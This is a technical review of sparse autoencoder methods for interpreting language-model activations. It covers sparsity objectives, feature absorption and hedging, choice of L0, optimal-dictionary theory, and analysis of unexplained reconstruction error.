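TopK and BatchTopK fix the number of latents that can be active instead of using a penalty. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the code.

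| Objective | What it charges for or limits | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of latent values | Shrinks every value and removes the smallest |
| L0 with JumpReLU | Number of active latents | Removes weak concepts |
| TopK | The same number of latents on every input | Too many latents on simple inputs, too few on complicated ones |
| BatchTopK | Average number of latents | One cut-off for all latents, though they may need different ones |
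| Description length | Bits needed to send the code | Result depends on the coding scheme |

These biases differ, but L1, L0, TopK and BatchTopK all reward explaining an input with fewer latents. Under L1 and L0, using fewer latents directly lowers the penalty. TopK and BatchTopK fix the number of active latents, so using fewer for one thing leaves more to explain something else that would otherwise be missed.

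### A parent and a child

Suppose a parent concept, such as "dog", is present in 20 per cent of inputs, and a child concept, such as "labrador", is present in 5 per cent, always together with the parent. The model represents the two concepts as perpendicular unit vectors, and each is either present in amount 1 or absent. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each vector. A second dictionary uses the parent's vector for its first latent and the sum of the two vectors for its second, so the second latent alone can reconstruct an input containing both concepts.

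| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful code | Merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 80% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Parent only | 15% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Parent and child | 5% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Average L0 | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average sum of values | | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Error | | 0 | 0 |

The value 1.41 is the square root of 2, the length of the summed direction before it is scaled to length one. Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, but the merged one has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty, so its loss is lower for any positive λ. More data of the same kind would not change this.

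Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. The parent's latent still looks like a latent for the parent, but it has a hole wherever the child is present. They also proved that nothing stops training from moving from the faithful dictionary to the merged one. The encoder can subtract a fraction δ of the child's direction from the parent latent's input while the decoder adds the same fraction of the parent's direction to the child's latent. The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls all the way. (Their proof doesn't hold decoder directions at length one, so in this example the penalty would fall to 0.20 instead of 0.22.)

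One test used four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each representing a feature. One feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. When all four were independent, an L1 SAE recovered them perfectly. When one rare feature could occur only with the common one, absorption appeared, but the other two features were unaffected.

Absorption is less complete when feature strengths vary, because one merged latent can't represent changes in the proportion of parent to child. Chanin and colleagues found that the parent's latent then makes a small correction. In one of their examples, it had the value 0.22 when the parent was present at full strength together with the child, and zero when the parent was at three-quarters strength. Absorption also weakened, but still occurred, when the hierarchy was imperfect. If the child could occur alone 5 per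 cent of the time, the parent's latent was active at 0.67 when both were present.

Suppose instead that the parent has four children, each present in 5 per cent of inputs, and that exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. The faithful dictionary needs five latents and has an L0 of 0.40. A dictionary with one merged latent per child needs only four and has an L0 of 0.20, again with no error, but it has no latent for the parent. A researcher looking for the parent would find four narrower concepts and might conclude that the model lacks the general one.

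Absorption is a particular problem for a search for primitives, because a primitive will often be present together with a more specific concept that the model builds from it. Those are the conditions under which absorption leaves a concept with no latent of its own, or with one that fails to activate on some inputs where the concept is present.

### Colours and shapes

Dictionaries can also lose concepts that have no hierarchy between them. Suppose each input is a coloured shape, with three possible colours and three possible shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common. The model has six perpendicular directions and represents a red triangle as "red" plus "triangle". A dictionary with the six true atoms uses two latents on every input, and their values sum to 2. A dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, uses one latent with a value of 1.41. Both reconstruct the model's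 representations exactly, but the nine-atom dictionary has a lower L0 and L1.

Because of the penalty, the nine-atom dictionary has atoms for red triangles, red circles and red squares, but none for red. It would also have no atom for a blue square if blue squares never occurred in the training data, whereas the six-atom dictionary could still represent one.

The sparsity objective doesn't replace the true atoms with atoms for combinations here, mostly because there are too few latents. With ten attributes that each take ten values, the true dictionary needs 100 atoms and the dictionary of combinations needs ten billion. Real dictionaries can't hold all of those combinations, but they can hold the most common ones. It also helps if attributes vary in strength, since a single red-triangle atom can't represent an input that is strongly red and only faintly triangular.

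Even in toy data, it can be hard to tell whether an SAE has made this mistake. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that an L1 penalty produced combinations instead of the true features in a model with two hidden dimensions. After a reader worked through the mathematics, the paper's author accepted that the true features of one dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE wasn't learning combinations there.

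### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given accuracy. If a dictionary has D latents and each value takes B bits, describing one activation takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Activating fewer latents shortens the message, but specifying which ones are active takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. An SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per value, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

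At the sparse extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token passage and give its description length as 13,993 bits. They seem to have multiplied by 7 where their formula adds it, and the formula gives about 2,006 bits. With that figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two are exact.

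Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, the sparsest had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE whose latents resembled pen strokes, which seem more sensible as parts of a digit. They did not run the experiment on a language model.

Description length alone does not settle either worked example. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that people should be able to understand each latent separately, so they add up the bits needed to send each latent's signal. In the parent-and-child example, sending two separate on-off signals takes 1.01 bits per input with the faithful dictionary and 0.90 with the merged one. An ordinary SAE chosen for its short description would still absorb the parent.

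They propose a tree-shaped code that sends the child's signal only when the parent is on. This reduces the number of bits the faithful dictionary needs to 0.88, below the merged one's 0.90. But the merged dictionary would also need only 0.88 bits with a code that made use of its latents never being active together, because the two dictionaries distinguish the same three kinds of input. The preference for the faithful dictionary therefore comes from choosing a code that suits hierarchies.

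The colours and shapes give a similar result. If the code signals separately whether each element is present, the six true atoms take 5.51 bits and the nine combinations take 4.53. If the code instead sends one colour and one shape, or one of the nine combinations, both take 3.17 bits. The six-atom dictionary then has a small advantage because the dictionary itself takes fewer bits to send. Description length can therefore favour the true atoms, but choosing a code that makes it do so requires knowing roughly how the concepts are organised.

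### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few examples of words and their first letters, then took the activation at the word it had to classify. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the SAE latent closest to the probe's direction. None of the SAEs matched the probes. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

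One latent in an early layer looked like a good detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the S probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, active on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

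They then checked whether this contribution affected the model's answer. Setting the "short" latent to zero changed the model's preference for the correct letter much more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when they removed the S component from that latent's direction before repeating the test. So on "short", the activation contained the S direction and the model used it, even though the latent that appeared to represent it was off. Anyone relying on that latent would have wrongly concluded that the concept was missing from this token.

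To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly even though all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed only if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakly active. It also works only up to layer 17, because after that the model has moved the letter information to another token.

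Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained themselves on smaller sets of layers in other models. Absorption was more common in sparser SAEs and in wider ones. First letters are an unusually tidy hierarchy, so the rates may not carry over to other concepts. But the experiment shows that absorption happens outside toy data and that neither L1 nor TopK prevents it.

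### Feature hedging and a wrong L0

Making the dictionary smaller to avoid absorption causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, it mixes correlated features together. The reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, causes this mixing, which gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller.

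Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, which is present in 10 per cent of inputs without A and 30 per cent of inputs with A. SAEs usually add a constant to every reconstruction, and this constant can supply an average amount of B. When A is present, the best guess for B is 0.2 higher, so the squared error is smallest if A's latent also includes 0.2 of B's direction. This moves the latent away from A's direction. If B were rarer when A is present, the latent would also move away from A's direction, but by including a negative amount of B.

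Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an L0 that is too low has the same effect, even when there are enough latents. They built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, about 11 of them active at a time, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with three different values of L0:

- At 11, the correct value, the SAE recovered all the features exactly.
- At 5, every latent mixed several features, and those for frequent features were especially bad.
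- At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then gave the true dictionary an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE's was 2.73. So when L0 is too low, training moves away from the true dictionary because a wrong one reconstructs better. They prove that the true dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the true features and set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct 2, which was enough for training to mix the features.

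This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the one with less error at a given L0. Such a plot could lead researchers to reject a method that always returned the true features.

Training still found the correct features when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11, but many latents stayed mixed when it started too low and was raised. A researcher who is unsure of the right L0 should probably err on the high side.

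Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test for a wrong L0 without knowing the features by computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. Latents that mix the same features should be more similar to one another, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0. In the artificial data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Probes built on small sets of latents also did best at about that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which this evidence suggests is too sparse.

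Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the test has limits. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the test is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at identifying the right one. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma appeared to become cleaner while others became more mixed, and they suspect that the setting was too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter study, the cleanest latents for first letters in the first half of the same model came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50, well below 200. The two studies used different SAEs and different measures, but a setting that works for one kind of concept evidently need not work for another.

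### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The examples so far show that particular dictionaries lose concepts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks more generally which latents can coexist in a dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty. He assumes an encoder that always finds the best code, so his results concern the objective and not the crude encoders of real SAEs.

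He derives a condition that every such dictionary must satisfy. For two latents with perpendicular directions, the condition is that while either is off, the other must sometimes be at or below its average and sometimes at or above it. Two independent features meet this condition easily, but a parent and child such as "dog" and "labrador" do not, because whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is also off, and therefore below its average. The condition changes at other angles, but a child that is active only with its parent can meet it only if the two directions are identical.

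A faithful parent-and-child pair is therefore never a stable optimum under this objective. The merged dictionary satisfies the condition because its two latents are never active together. Dorrell treats feature splitting, in which a general latent such as "maths" is replaced by "geometry" and "topology" in a larger SAE, as another way to satisfy the same condition. In his account, absorption is splitting with a leftover category for instances of the parent that belong to none of the listed children.

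Dorrell checked the condition on an L1 SAE for GPT-2 small. On the English web text used for training, he found no violations among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 sufficiently active latents. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to code. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active across French Wikipedia, including everywhere that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was active. The objective would produce no parent-and-child pairs on the training data whether or not GPT-2 has hierarchies, so their absence there is not evidence that it lacks them.

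The same theory describes what happens as a dictionary grows without limit. If an activation uses two latents, a new latent pointing straight at it could reconstruct it just as well with a smaller total value, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. With enough latents, the optimum has a separate atom for every direction in which activations lie, measured from the SAE's constant. The nine combinations of colour and shape are a small example. So under an L1 penalty, a larger dictionary does not in general converge on the model's own atoms.

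Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can miss a feature altogether, leaving it in the reconstruction error, if the feature varies widely enough while each latent is off. A stronger sparsity penalty lets the dictionary leave out more. Because latents in most SAEs can't take negative values, the optimum splits a single dimension that is active on more than half of inputs between two latents with opposite directions. Someone looking for one general concept might therefore find two that seem unrelated. Dorrell cites Sun and colleagues, who found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and saw them disappear when latents could take negative values.

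A stronger penalty can also remove the children in a hierarchy instead of the parent. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a family of k children that are active at the same time, each with a component of size α that the shared parent direction doesn't reproduce. Using the parent's direction alone gives a lower loss once the penalty λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). This formula follows if one parent latent adds a penalty of λ and leaves an error of α² per child, while separate latents add λ each and leave no error. With three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.375. So a search may miss either the general concept or the specific ones, depending on the λ the researcher chose and on how the concepts occur together.

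These theories describe idealised cases. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, he derives them only for the L1 objective, and he tested them on pairs and small sets of latents. The theories still help interpret a null result, because they identify some concepts that a search would miss even if it worked as intended.

### How much better settings can repair

Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that many of these failures come from bad settings. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE with the correct L0 recovered all 50 features, and hedging decreases as dictionaries get wider. JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same artificial data settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty weights, so the right value may not be hard to find. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) similarly summarises earlier toy studies as showing that ordinary SAEs find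 the right atoms in favourable conditions and fail in specific ways when features form hierarchies.

This is a good reply to the results on hedging, since widening the dictionary reduces hedging, and it means that a null result from a narrow SAE with an L0 of 30 deserves little weight. It is less convincing for absorption, because Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs and concluded that changing size or sparsity would not solve the problem. Dorrell's condition also applies at any width, so adding latents does not make a faithful parent-and-child pair stable under an L1 objective.

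Setting L0 directly helps somewhat more than adjusting a penalty. In the parent-and-child example, if an SAE is allowed an average of exactly 0.25 active latents, the merged and faithful dictionaries both have zero error, so the objective favors neither. But in a real SAE with a limited L0, the objective still favors merging because it frees a place for another feature.

A more promising repair is to change the objective so that it rewards general concepts. A Matryoshka SAE does this because its small first group of latents favours common concepts, and it did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on planted features. Other researchers build trees of latents into the SAE, but the trees have to match how the concepts are related. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* cites an argument by Cao and colleagues that even if a child latent is active only when its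 parent is, this is not enough to show a hierarchy of meaning.

These designs have not solved the problem so far. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current methods on images and found that absorption, both complete and partial, systematically damaged the hierarchies. Results may differ for text, but this is a reason not to assume that a hierarchical SAE would have found a missing parent.

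### What agreement between objectives would add

A null result under one objective supports only the conclusion that a dictionary favoured by that objective, at this width and sparsity, has no latent for the concept. It is evidence about the model only to the extent that the objective would have kept such a latent. The objective may keep one for a concept that often occurs in sizeable amounts without its close relatives. But when a parent concept's children cover all its occurrences, an L1 objective favours a dictionary without a latent for the parent, whether or not the model has a direction for it. The detection rate s is then close to zero, so a miss barely changes the odds that the model lacks the direction.

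Agreement between sparsity objectives is stronger evidence the more their biases differ. If a JumpReLU or Gated SAE also fails to find a concept that an L1 SAE missed, shrinkage becomes a less likely explanation. If the concept is still missing when L0 rises from 30 to 200 or more, hedging becomes less likely too. But failing to find a latent for a general concept with L1, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK would tell us little about absorption, because all four reward using fewer latents. A Matryoshka or tree-shaped SAE would be a better additional test, if someone had first shown on planted hierarchies that it finds parent concepts. If it found 60 per cent of the planted parents, one miss would multiply the odds that the concept is absent by 2.5, which could be more evidence than another dozen L1 dictionaries would add.

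Even if every method failed to find a concept, the assumptions they share would remain untested. Each method reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, and nearly all rule out negative coefficients. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets one latent take both signs, but no change to the sparsity objective removes the assumption of fixed directions. Failure under every objective is therefore at most evidence that the model does not store the concept as a direction.

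## What the unexplained part of the activations shows

Looking for concepts one at a time gives little idea of how much a dictionary has missed altogether. The reconstruction error covers everything at once. It is the difference f(x) − f̂(x), which the literature on errors usually writes as

x − SAE(x),

with x standing for the activation itself. If a model has primitives that the dictionary lacks, they should be somewhere in this remainder. But it will also contain anything the model did not build from primitives, along with the SAE's own mistakes about concepts it has already found.

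### What researchers have measured

Shi and colleagues collected published figures for the three measurements that share the name dark matter.

| What is left unexplained | Model | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | At most 35% |
| Variance in the activations | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 18.6%, extrapolated to very large dictionaries |
| Influence along paths in a diagram of the computation | An 18-layer model | 39% |
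| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

The figure for paths depends heavily on the counting method. In these diagrams, influence passes from input to output through latents and through error nodes, which stand for whatever the reconstructions miss. When each layer had its own separate latents, 63 per cent of the influence ran through at least one error node. With the same number of latents, each able to write to several layers, this fell to 39 per cent. But the average path also shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and a shorter path has fewer places where an error node could occur. A score based on single links instead of whole paths rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

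Claims about an irreducible error rest on the variance figures.

### A constant that scaling does not remove

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, found in 2024 that reconstruction error falls with the number of latents D roughly as

error = c + a × D^(−b).

The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the constant c stays. Its source is unsettled. One suggested explanation is that activations might have a component with less structure than a sparse sum of directions, something like Gaussian noise.

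*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fits the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with an L0 of about 60. In the fit, the unexplained share of variance is 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317), where D is the number of latents. That is about 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for a million. Halving the part above the constant 0.186 takes about nine times as many latents, and coming within one percentage point of the constant would take about 47 million.

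Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on pure Gaussian data with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. There the exponent b was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the real activations, as Shi and colleagues report. Making a dictionary 64 times as wide cuts the error by two-thirds when the exponent is 0.26, but by only 15 per cent when it is 0.04. The error from an unstructured component would therefore look nearly constant over the range of dictionary sizes anyone can train. This makes the suggestion about noise plausible, but it also means that c may be falling very slowly rather than staying constant.

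### Predicting the error from the activation

If the unexplained part were unstructured noise, nobody could predict much about it. Engels and colleagues tested how well it can be predicted for 329 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because those are easier to reconstruct. They fitted linear predictions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variance that a prediction reproduces.

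They first predicted the squared length of the error, one number per token, from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. For most of the SAEs, R² was between 0.70 and 0.95, though it dropped in the first and last few layers. Predictions from the token's identity, the number of active latents or how badly the model predicted the next token were much worse, though token identity did better in the first few layers.

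Their explanation is that the error consists largely of features the SAE hasn't learned. For example, two perpendicular features might have sizes 3 and 1 whenever they are active. The squared length of their sum is then 9 with only the first active, 1 with only the second, and 10 with both. Three times the first coordinate plus the second predicts these squared lengths exactly. The prediction becomes approximate if the sizes vary or the directions overlap, but it should still be good for a sum of nearly perpendicular features.

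If an SAE reconstructs computer code poorly, for example, and the model has a direction for "this is code", that direction predicts a large error whatever the error is made of. So a predictable error length shows that the SAE fails systematically, but is only weak evidence that the error is a sum of unlearned features.

Predicting the whole error vector is harder. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it fell as dictionaries got wider and as L0 rose. Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error is predictable, but they averaged R² over the entries of the vector. Shi and colleagues point out that this average need not equal the share of the total error variance that is explained.

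A linear map from the activation tends to predict the error much better when a direction is missing than when the latent for a known direction activates incorrectly. If a concept has its own perpendicular direction but no latent, the activation's component along that direction goes straight into the error, and a linear map can copy it exactly. Suppose instead that the concept has a latent and is present in a tenth of inputs, with strength 1 in half of them and strength 2 in the other half. If the latent reproduces the strong cases but misses the weak ones, the error is 1 in the weak cases and 0 in all others, and the best linear prediction explains only about 17 per cent of its variance.

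Shrinkage alone does not explain the linear error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, and losing a fixed fraction of each activation would produce a linear error. But the predicted error would then point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was only about 0.5.

### The split into linear and nonlinear error

Writing B for the best linear map from activations to errors, Engels and colleagues divide the error into two parts:

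linear error = Bx
nonlinear error = x − SAE(x) − Bx

The share of the activation's variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map accounts for is

nonlinear share = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + Bx).

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. The total error kept falling, so the linear part must have accounted for the decrease. The same pattern held token by token, and the tokens that large SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that small SAEs reconstructed poorly.

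For the Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 latents, the two parts were about equal. The fitted total is 31 per cent of the variance, so the nonlinear part is about 16 per cent. The fitted constant is 18.6 per cent, which would leave about 3 per cent that is linear but remains however wide the dictionary is. Engels and colleagues call the remaining 12 per cent or so absent features, because a larger dictionary removes them. These numbers are rough, and the last two depend on extrapolating both trends.

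The nonlinear share also may not stay flat in every layer. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, it fell somewhat as the SAEs got wider, although they had too few SAEs to be sure.

### Tests on the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues then applied the length test to each part to see whether the two differ in kind. The nonlinear error's length was harder to predict than the linear error's, while the full activation's length was almost perfectly predictable.

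They also trained two new SAEs, one on the linear part of one dictionary's error and one on the nonlinear part. The SAE for the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent. The linear part's SAE also had latents that scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability.

These differences go in the expected direction, but they are small. If the linear part were mostly features that the first SAE has no latents for, we would expect a second SAE trained only on that part to capture most of it, but it still misses more than half. The features may be too rare to learn from 100 million tokens, or much of the linear part may not consist of sparse features.

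The third approach was to try to reduce the nonlinear error. Gradient pursuit keeps the dictionary fixed but replaces the SAE's fast encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each input, using the same number of them. It lowered the total error by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear share almost unchanged. With this dictionary, then, the crude encoder is not the main source of the nonlinear error. But the dictionary was trained to suit that encoder, so one trained with a better search might do better.

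Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into layer 20 (the previous layer and the attention and feed-forward blocks). Each predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own output predicted 50 per cent, but some of this is to be expected because the nonlinear error contains SAE(x) by definition.

### Why missing features can look nonlinear

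Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features without a latent, a dense component that no sparse code could capture, and errors the SAE makes in the directions or amounts of known features. They suspect that the linear part of the error comes mostly from the first two sources and the nonlinear part mostly from the third.

They checked this by running an SAE on its own reconstructions instead of real activations, so that they knew every feature involved. They removed some latents, added noise to the input to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error.

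A second check failed. Engels and colleagues built activations by summing random directions, with about 100 active at once out of 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space. They imitated an imperfect SAE by leaving some directions out of the reconstruction. They added no noise, so the nonlinear share should have been zero. Instead it followed a parabola, rising and then falling as they left out more directions. They attribute this to random vectors being a poor substitute for real features.

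Overlap between directions is enough to explain the parabola, though they may be right. Suppose that the directions spread evenly over the space and that those missing from the SAE's reconstruction carry a share q of the variance. A linear map can't separate the missing features from the reconstructed ones, because both kinds lie in every dimension. Its closest prediction of the missing part is q times the whole activation, which leaves a nonlinear share of q(1 − q). This share is zero when q is 0 or 1 and greatest when q is 1/2.

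If 31 per cent of the variance is missing, the formula gives a nonlinear share of 21 per cent, even though every feature is a direction and the only problem is a shortage of latents. The formula doesn't fully account for the results on Gemma. When the missing variance fell to 22 per cent, the calculated share would have fallen to 17 per cent, but the measured share stayed roughly flat. Real features are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Still, some of what looks nonlinear could be ordinary directions that the dictionary lacks.

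### What the three explanations predict

Each explanation can account for each part of the error.

| Part of the error | Primitives absent | Methods inadequate | Target ill-posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shrinks with width | More atoms approximate a continuous spread of activations more closely | Rarer primitives get latents | Wider dictionaries divide the same content differently |
| Linear, remains | Dense content not made of basic units | Primitives that are active too often for a sparse code, or too rarely to learn | Size depends on the objective and L0 |
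| Nonlinear | Results of computation that don't separate into directions | Wrong amounts, missed activations, overlapping directions | Size depends on L0 and on using a linear map as the dividing line |

The strongest evidence that the methods are inadequate concerns the linear part. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recall in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

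They also trained SAEs on medical text alone, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. Compared with Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size, theirs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance and left less linear error. The remaining error was more purely nonlinear. One would expect this if part of the linear error came from features too rare to get a latent in a general dictionary. But nearly all of their 195,000 texts were exam questions in a uniform format, which must be easier to reconstruct than text in general. Since some error remained, the result also doesn't support their stronger claim that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn every feature a domain requires.

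The evidence from the nonlinear part of the error is more evenly balanced. Engels and colleagues found that this part shrinks as L0, the number of latents active per token, rises. Defenders of primitives can argue that the SAE needed more latents to describe each token, while sceptics can reply that using more latents improves any approximation. If the target is ill-posed, the boundary between explained and unexplained should move with the SAE's settings, as it does. Some of the error may also come from concepts that the model represents as curves, which straight atoms can only approximate piece by piece.

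### Whether the error matters to the model

The model might never use the missing variance. The usual test replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Engels and colleagues put each part of the error back in turn. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is not just inert noise. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from circuits built out of latents, and that the circuits performed much worse when those nodes were in the residual stream, the main activation that one layer passes to the next.

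Wes Gurnee argued in 2024 that SAE errors are pathological. According to Engels and colleagues, he found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This could mean that SAEs systematically leave out or distort whatever the model depends on most.

Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, responded by changing the baseline. They moved activations along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Compared with this new baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

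The choice of baseline matters because a random direction spreads equally over all dimensions, including many in which real activations hardly differ. If a model responded to only 200 of 2,000 dimensions, about a tenth of a random error's squared length would lie in those 200 dimensions, whereas nearly all of the squared length of the difference between two real activations might lie in them.

The baseline of realistic differences favored in the replies seems methodologically better, but the damage remains. The replies show that the errors lie in directions that matter about as much as ordinary differences between texts. An SAE would produce such an error if it left out a primitive, confused a concept with a closely related one, or got the amount of a concept wrong.

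Two studies from 2026 suggest that some of the remainder is of little use to the model. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) train one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, they choose the layer where the activation contributes most to predicting the next token, as measured by a gradient (the rate at which the prediction changes with small changes to the activation). With 64 active latents, replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowered the model's loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the improvement to the sparse code removing parts of the activation perpendicular to the direction that helps the prediction, and support this with interventions and a fine-tuning experiment.

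If so, part of the error is not a missing primitive, or at least not one that helps predict that token. But the method chooses the layer using the true next token, which a model doesn't have when it generates text. Zeng and colleagues point out that the activation itself depends only on earlier text, but the choice of which activation to replace still depends on the answer, so the size of the gain calls for some caution. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, here on a single prediction, and something that doesn't affect the next token may still affect a later one.

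Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, use a broader measure of relevance. They estimate how much a small change in each direction at a layer affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 short prompts, and rank the directions by that effect. In Gemma 2 2B, they call the top 1,536 directions live and the other 768 quiet. Removing the quiet directions from the raw activations improved concept detection on SAEBench. Removing them helped their own SAE only slightly when a classifier could use very few latents, and not at all when it could use more.

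This is decent evidence that the quiet directions contain less of the information that concept detectors use. Noroozi and colleagues add that these directions are not necessarily empty, or irrelevant in every context. A direction that has a large effect on only a few prompts will count as quiet when its effect is averaged over many, and such a direction could represent a rare but genuine concept.

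Shi and colleagues build on 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues, which shows that an important component can account for little of the variance. As Shi and colleagues describe it, Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors in an Anthropic model and split each into a sparse sum of directions that affect particular output words and a remainder. The sparse sum accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping the sparse sums of two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainders did so on 5 per cent. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

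If such figures hold more widely, the share of missing variance is a poor guide to what the model has lost. A dictionary could miss most of what affects the output while leaving out 7 per cent of the variance, or miss little of it while leaving out 30 per cent. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment didn't test how much of the influential component an SAE reconstructs.

### A good score that hides a failure

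Explained variance can also mislead in the opposite way. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. These massive activations make later layers attend to those tokens largely regardless of the text. They also stretch the set of activations along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most.

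Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten models and measured the error along this direction separately from the error in everything else, which they call content. If the direction has a share w of the variance, then

total unexplained share = w × (share unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (share of content unexplained).

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly disappears and the content error is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. This factor was about 890 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the content variance unexplained. Reconstructing only the dominant direction would have explained about 99.9 per cent of the total variance.

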